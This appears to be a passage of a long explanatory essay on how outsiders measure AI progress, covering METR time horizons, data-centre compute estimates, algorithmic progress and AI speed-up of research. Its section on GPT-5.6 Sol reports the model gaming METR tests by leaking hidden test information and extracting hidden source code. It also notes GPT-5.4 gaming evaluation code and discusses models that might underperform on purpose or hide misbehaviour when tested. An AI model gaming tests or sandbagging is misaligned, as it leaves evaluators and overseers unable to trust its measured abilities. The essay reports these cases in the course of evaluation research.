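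The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end because few tasks limit it. METR calculates the interval by refitting the curve to many random resamples of its tasks and attempts. When a resample omits the long tasks that the model failed, the model is in nearly the same position as the one with ten out of ten. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it cannot, and that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

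Other reasonable ways of calculating the horizon from the same attempts give quite different answers:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published figure | About 14.5 hours |
| Corrected figure | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, with every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 hours |
| Corrected, with an allowance for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
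| Private tasks only, with the same allowance | 5 h 20 min |

The third figure seems paradoxical because improving the model's results shortened its horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length.

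The allowance for errors in human times corrects a different problem, which is that the largest entries in any noisy list are more likely to be overestimates. The tasks listed as longest are therefore probably shorter than they look. To estimate the effect, METR added random errors to the human times, recorded how much the horizon changed and extrapolated back to no error. The method is very uncertain, since adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes did nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts goes in the opposite direction, so it is not clear that the true figure is below 12 hours.

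METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method, and even the lowest figure in the table reaches only the edge of the published interval. Comparisons between models are more certain than any one model's horizon, because all the models take the same tasks. If METR has overestimated the length of every long task by a factor of two, the horizons of two strong models will both be about twice as long as they should be, but their ratio will hardly change.

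For example, in January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. After Opus 4.6's result of 12 hours appeared, she called her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take that figure literally.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The bottom of the interval is below the central estimate for Opus 4.6. On this evidence alone, an outsider could not have told whether the new model was a modest or a large advance.

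Cheating was a further difficulty when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

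| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves five honestly, fails one and cheats on four. With a slope of 1, counting the cheating as failure gives a score of five out of ten and a horizon of 8 hours. Leaving out the four tasks gives five out of six and 40 hours, and counting them as successes gives nine out of ten and 72 hours.

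None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had kept trying, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding the attempts assumes the remaining tasks are a fair sample, but a model may well cheat most on tasks where it is stuck. In Sol's case, excluding them also removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

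*GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, describes an earlier and milder case. GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if gaming the test counted as success, which is 2.3 times as long. For Sol, the ratio was at least 24.

METR treated none of Sol's figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. In effect, it stayed close to the background. An estimate that relies on the trend may miss a departure from it. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

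### Errors that push one way

Readers can at least see from a wide interval that an estimate is uncertain, but the interval does not show bias. More measurements of the same kind do not remove bias either, just as more readings from the thermometer that hung in the sun would still be too high.

If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model can repeat answers it could not have worked out, and this contamination raises its score. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public, including all 5 from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Removing the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of the RE-Bench tasks.

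METR doubts that contamination explains this suspicious-looking pattern. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorised answers, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other problems of the same type. METR thinks the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

Faulty tests usually push scores down. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question in 20 on the shallower of the two imaginary benchmarks above. A perfect model would score 95%, the score expected of a model at about 174 index points, so no model could appear better than that. When METR updated its suite, it removed 15 tasks and revised others, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to game. Tasks that are easy to game push scores up, so the net effect depends on the mix of faults.

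Evaluators can also fail to get a model's best work out of it. They have to give it enough computation and choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and passes its actions and their results back and forth. Mistakes in either can only make the model look weaker than it is. In January METR also replaced its old testing software with software that used a different scaffold. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Its task scores were significantly lower on the new software, as were o3's, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed. METR now adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks before the main test and checks whether the model had enough computation. This process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR has skipped some releases.

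A model that recognises a test poses a harder problem. METR observed that Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. Such a model might raise its score by finding weaknesses in the scoring, or lower it by doing less than it can if it expects a high score to bring restrictions. METR does not claim that Sol held anything back, but it is concerned about later models. If they misbehave less in tests, they may have improved or they may have learned to avoid detection, and METR says that a conventional test before release cannot show which.

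### Harder tests and real work

AI companies have run out of hard tests for their own models too. METR noted in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so they could no longer measure gains. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. A survey has no maximum score, but 16 people who may share the same impressions are a weak substitute for a measurement.

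Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements of public models on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are far from saturated, but people have to judge the results, which is slower than automatic scoring and open to disagreement.

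Companies can also measure how often their models succeed at the work their staff do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are close to the middle of the curve, where a test is most informative.

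Applying METR's formula to these results, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks provide little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the same results can suggest fast or slow progress depending on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

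Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concentrates on the 80% horizon. He also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He compares these with horizons projected from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. The projections are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google, and he concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about current abilities.

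Part of that gap comes from the projection. The rule of thumb fits the models METR could measure, but nobody has checked it beyond them. For a model ten points above Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 4 hours, the rule gives a horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon takes seven points to double, the figure is 11 hours. Most of the gap would remain without any projection, because the 4 hours measured for Mythos Preview is already 15 times the figure at OpenAI.

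The tasks differ as well. METR's are self-contained, with a definite right answer, and METR times people who are new to the problem. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers. A task that METR rates at five hours could then take a researcher at OpenAI half an hour, and a model that can do it would have a horizon of five hours on one scale and 30 minutes on the other.

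## Estimating compute and algorithmic progress from outside

A better test score does not show whether a developer used more computation or better methods. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and published figures usually cover only the final training run, leaving out experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI probably needed more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

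Researchers combine training compute and improvements in methods into one measure, effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with older methods. If a developer doubles its training compute and its new methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

### When measurements cannot settle the question

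Rudolf Kalman, whose filter merges forecasts with measurements, also gave control theory the idea of an observable state, one that can be worked out from measured outputs. A train's speed is observable from its position, because two readings ten minutes apart are enough to calculate it. The speed of a boat through the water is not observable from its positions as it travels down a river, because they give only the sum of that speed and the speed of the current. If the boat covers 12 km in an hour, it may be making 8 with a current of 4, or 10 with a current of 2, and more readings do not help. Stopping the engine would show which is true, because the boat would then drift at 4 km an hour in the first case and 2 in the second.

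Hardware and methods combine in the same way, except that they multiply. Suppose capability data show effective compute growing 20-fold a year. Hardware may have grown fivefold and methods fourfold, or hardware twofold and methods tenfold. Here is what happens if hardware stops growing after two years:

| Growth in effective compute since the start | Hardware 5×, methods 4× | Hardware 2×, methods 10× |
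|---|---|---|
| After one year | 20 | 20 |
| After two years | 400 | 400 |
| After three years | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| After four years | 6,400 | 40,000 |

The assimilation formulas give the same result. In logarithms, the growth rates of hardware and methods add up. If their background errors are unrelated, each with variance 1, and capability data measure the sum perfectly, then each gain is 0.5 and each variance falls to 0.5. But the variance of the difference between the two rates stays at 2, so the split still comes entirely from the forecaster's background. A direct measurement of either rate would determine the other, and hardware is much easier to measure because it takes up space and uses electricity.

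### Finding and measuring data centres

Companies train frontier models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation finds these buildings through company announcements, news reports, databases and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's staff looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

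Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has large cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans on the cooling units, Epoch AI buys images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

The chips turn their electricity into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI estimates that capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow given in a permit for the site corresponds to almost exactly the same capacity.

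The next step is to convert power into computing capacity. Suppose a building has 100 cooling units that remove 1.5 MW each, and this is 1.25 times the cooling the computing equipment needs. The equipment can then draw 120 MW, called the IT power. If each chip draws 1 kW and the rest of the servers and network add 74%, Epoch AI's usual allowance, that is enough power for about 69,000 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, the building has about 170,000 H100-equivalents, the unit in which Epoch AI reports computing capacity. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

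Local permits give a separate estimate of a data center's power. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so companies usually need an air quality permit that lists them. Companies often install enough generators to cover peak demand, though increasingly not at the largest sites. Some companies also publish their power or chip numbers. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

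### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference figures, where these were available. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the formula for cooling towers gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

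The largest site by current IT power in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene about 824. If the errors for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are independent and as large as Epoch AI says, the chance that New Carlisle is larger is only about 60%. A 6 November report in Epoch AI's *Publications* instead ranks the sites by computing capacity and puts Colossus 2 first, which implies that its chips do more calculations per watt.

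Growth is easier to estimate than size because an error that affects every estimate equally cancels out, though errors that differ between estimates remain. If each of two figures a year apart may be off by a factor of 1.4, the growth between them may be off by about 1.6. In the example above, if measured hardware growth were fivefold, the improvement in methods would be between 2.5-fold and 6.4-fold. Over three years, the same errors change the annual rate by a factor of only 1.17.

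Epoch AI's database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and those under 100 MW are hard to find. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders would also find it hard to check how Epoch AI reads its images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the published method does not explain this in detail. The consultancy SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells access to it.

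### From chip sales to a developer's share

Chip sales totals include chips in data centers that outside observers have not found. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales records are also incomplete. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

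Neither sales nor satellite images show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and the contracts are often secret. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combined company disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own data centre research into estimates for five developers. These are the figures for the end of 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

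| Developer | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 |

The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products, and outsiders do not know the proportions.

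OpenAI, the only one of these developers to disclose its power use over time, reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over the same two years, so the remaining factor of 1.8 comes from chips that do more calculations per watt. An outsider who counted only electricity would have mistaken this hardware improvement for better methods.

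Knowing a developer's total capacity still leaves its training compute uncertain. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A final run using 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and one using 300,000 would take 1.8 × 10²⁷. Either run would fit easily within OpenAI's total capacity, so the unknown share adds more uncertainty here than the factor of 1.4 in the power estimates.

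### Which models have an estimate

Training compute is easiest to estimate for open-weight models, whose internal numbers, called parameters, anyone can download. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number.

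With its data on open-weight models up to late May 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of training compute and the index scores (ECI) for many models. These are some of them:

| Model | Release | Training compute | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
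| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | None | – | 156 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | None | – | 158 |

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, other leading closed models of 2026, have no training compute estimate either. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed the year-old Grok 4 as having the largest known training run. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a model that is "probably Mythos 5".

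A forecaster could estimate the missing compute figure from the trend, since the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But at that rate, compute would have grown about 48-fold in the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew only 3.1-fold. A forecaster who relied on the trend would have overestimated GPT-5's compute 15-fold. To explain GPT-5's score, they would also have underestimated the improvement in methods by the same factor, or about threefold a year.

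The trend may also change. Part of the growth comes from training runs getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because it would be cheaper to start later with better chips and methods. It expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth of fivefold a year would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

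### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers can also estimate the improvement in methods directly, by comparing models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses data on hundreds of language models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later training that produced reasoning models such as o1.

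Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how fast the price of running a model of given ability had fallen. It looked only at open models, because the price of a closed model also depends on how much competition its developer faces. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, it estimated that algorithmic efficiency had improved about threefold a year.

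*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares these two estimates with a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The three figures imply halving times of 8, 7½ and 6 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one figure concerns pretraining, another concerns the cost of running finished models, and the third is an executive's guess.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure. It picks a score on a benchmark index run by the company Artificial Analysis and finds each model that reached that score with less training compute than any before it. It then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Repeating this for many scores and averaging the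 slopes, with weights chosen by judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. In the discussion of the post, three scores whose estimates do not depend on a set of questionable models still give 16-fold to 26-fold a year.

Estimated rates of algorithmic progress are sensitive to small errors in compute when the models being compared are only months apart. Suppose one model reached a given level of performance in January with 10²⁵ training operations, and another reached it in July with 10²⁴. The tenfold fall in six months is equivalent to 100-fold a year. If the second model actually used twice as much compute, the rate drops to 25-fold a year. If the models were three years apart, the same error would change the annual rate by a factor of only 1.26.

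Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in its newsletter, collects published estimates of progress in pretraining and finds error bars running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess for training as a whole is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. As a simple check, it compares the open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model does much better on a general knowledge test after about the same amount of training compute, which implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

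### Why the estimates differ

The MIRI figure measures how fast others can catch up with a level somebody has already reached, which is usually easier than reaching a new one. Developers can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and needed about 3% of the compute. A forecaster who applied the catch-up rate to the frontier would overestimate how fast the best developers are improving their methods. Developers can also tune models to benchmarks, which makes the fall in compute look larger than it is for real work.

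Estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. One Epoch AI paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. The table above also gives reason to doubt the assumption. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher, although the compute estimates for both models are speculative.

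Much of what these studies call algorithmic progress may be better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so 10-fold progress a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient. Their designs are too similar for algorithms alone to plausibly explain that gain. The newsletter suggests that filtered data and synthetic (model-generated) data are a large part of the explanation. It leaves open whether they are enough, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

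The other explanation, that some methods save more compute in larger training runs, causes more trouble for forecasting. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the newsletter discusses, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, so that figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

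If this pattern holds, hardware and methods do not simply multiply. In the example, methods kept improving fourfold or tenfold a year after hardware stopped growing. But if part of the measured improvement came from using old inventions at larger scale, that part would stop along with the hardware. Even a perfect measurement of compute would then give the right split for the past but the wrong forecast. The newsletter notes, however, that capabilities improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

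If gains from compute and better methods do multiply, and training compute grows fivefold a year, the effect of halting compute growth depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, progress, measured in logarithms, would continue at 41% of its earlier pace. At tenfold a year, it would continue at 59%. Across the range from twofold to fiftyfold, the figure runs from 30% to 71%.

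### What the lag of open-weight models shows

Outsiders can examine open-weight models in detail, so it would be useful if they could infer from them how far ahead closed developers' secret methods are. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 index points, which at 15 points a year is also about six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of 3.5 months.

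Open developers have less compute as well as no access to secret methods, so their lag of about four months doesn't measure the value of those methods alone. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and GPT-5's estimated training compute is 11 times that of Kimi K2.5. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it grows about 2.5-fold in four months. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could therefore be only four months behind only if its methods were about four times as efficient as theirs.

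That is hard to believe, and distillation is a more likely explanation. If training on the outputs of closed models cut compute about thirtyfold, as it did for DistilBERT, the closed developers' own methods could be more than seven times better than the open developers' and the lag would still be four months. Tuning open models to public benchmarks would also shorten the measured lag, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, the lag in October 2026 was six to seven months. One measured lag is not enough to separate the effects of compute, methods and copying, so the value of secret methods cannot be determined from it.

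The average also hides large swings. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one leading company makes an advance, then others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index.

Competitors can copy a model's outputs only after its release, so their lag behind that release doesn't include the time the method spent inside the company beforehand. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, its open reasoning model, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1 but at least fourteen months after OpenAI began the work that led to it.

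## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Unlike computing power, the research speed-up from AI tools doesn't show up in buildings or electricity use. Even the companies doing the research know its size only roughly, because they never see the same year's work done without AI.

Companies can measure how much code they produce, and AI has made code much faster to write, but research as a whole speeds up less. For example, a ten-hour research project might involve five hours of coding and five hours of other work, such as choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half hours, which is about 1.8 times faster. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take five hours, so it would only go twice as fast.

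In general, if a share s of the work goes g times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The result depends heavily on how much of the job is sped up. Tenfold faster coding makes the whole job 1.2 times as fast if coding is a fifth of it, and 3.6 times as fast if coding is four fifths. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the time people needed to review code became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it.

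### Trials with and without AI

For small tasks, a randomised trial supplies the missing comparison between work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

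The slowdown result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which several generations of models have since replaced. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' beliefs and the measurements still matters, because much of the later evidence is what people believe about their own work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI than without it, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI tools at the time.

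The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI. AI cuts six to 1.8 hours each and the other four to half an hour each, which saves 36% of the total time. If the developer submits only those six to a trial, the trial measures a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It also had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once, because they worked on one task while an agent worked on another. Both problems will get worse as the tools improve.

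### What technical workers report

Surveys do not require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders how much AI had changed their work, and tried to separate speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a large gain in speed but a small gain in value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

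The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The respondents and the trial participants were different groups, so both results could be right, but the gap is still a reason to discount the later figures.

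METR gives other reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. In the two cases where METR could inspect the published work, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain.

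Records of work are no easier to interpret. METR (2026) also analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that the tasks they did with the agent would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a soft upper bound, because saving time on the tasks staff gave the agent does not multiply the value of all their work by the same amount.

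### From code to finished software

Counting what programmers publish avoids relying on their impressions. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used Microsoft's usage records and public data to find when each developer first used an AI tool. They compared that developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because a developer with no recorded AI use today might still be using it privately.

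The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three, as multiples of earlier activity:

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
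| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that one can more easily stand in for the other. For a simple case, suppose that both matter equally and human effort stays the same. If AI produces q times as much, final output is multiplied by

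(0.5q⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

This is 1.21 for q = 2 and 1.26 for q = 10, and more code cannot raise it above 1.26. The limit is lower than the doubling in the ten-hour project because here nobody moves the hours saved on coding to other work.

More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but in the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study does not cover companies' internal software, which matters most in AI research. Releasing an app is also different from producing a research result.

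The share of code that AI writes also does not show how much it speeds up the work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

### What Anthropic's figures imply

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. It reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The Decoder points out that the real gain in productivity is unclear.

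The ten-hour example cannot explain this figure. If coding and other work stay in fixed proportions, a team that works 1.8 times as fast writes 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's staff must be writing code they would not have written before, and the question is how much that code is worth.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates how much AI speeds up AI research with a standard economic formula in which research output is code^β × other work^(1−β). If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, β is 0.5, and producing eight times as much code with no change in other work multiplies output per researcher by √8, or about 2.8.

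The estimated rise in researcher output barely changes if code can replace other work more or less easily than the formula assumes. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers would move their time away from coding, and AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to write eight times as much code. If it replaces other work well, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour would have to be only 4.2 times as productive. Researcher output rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

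The main weakness is the use of lines of code as a measure. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If it applies at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa gets a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain per researcher. His central estimate is 2.5-fold, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

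Researchers who work faster still have to wait for computers. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes research 1.77 times faster, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold gain.

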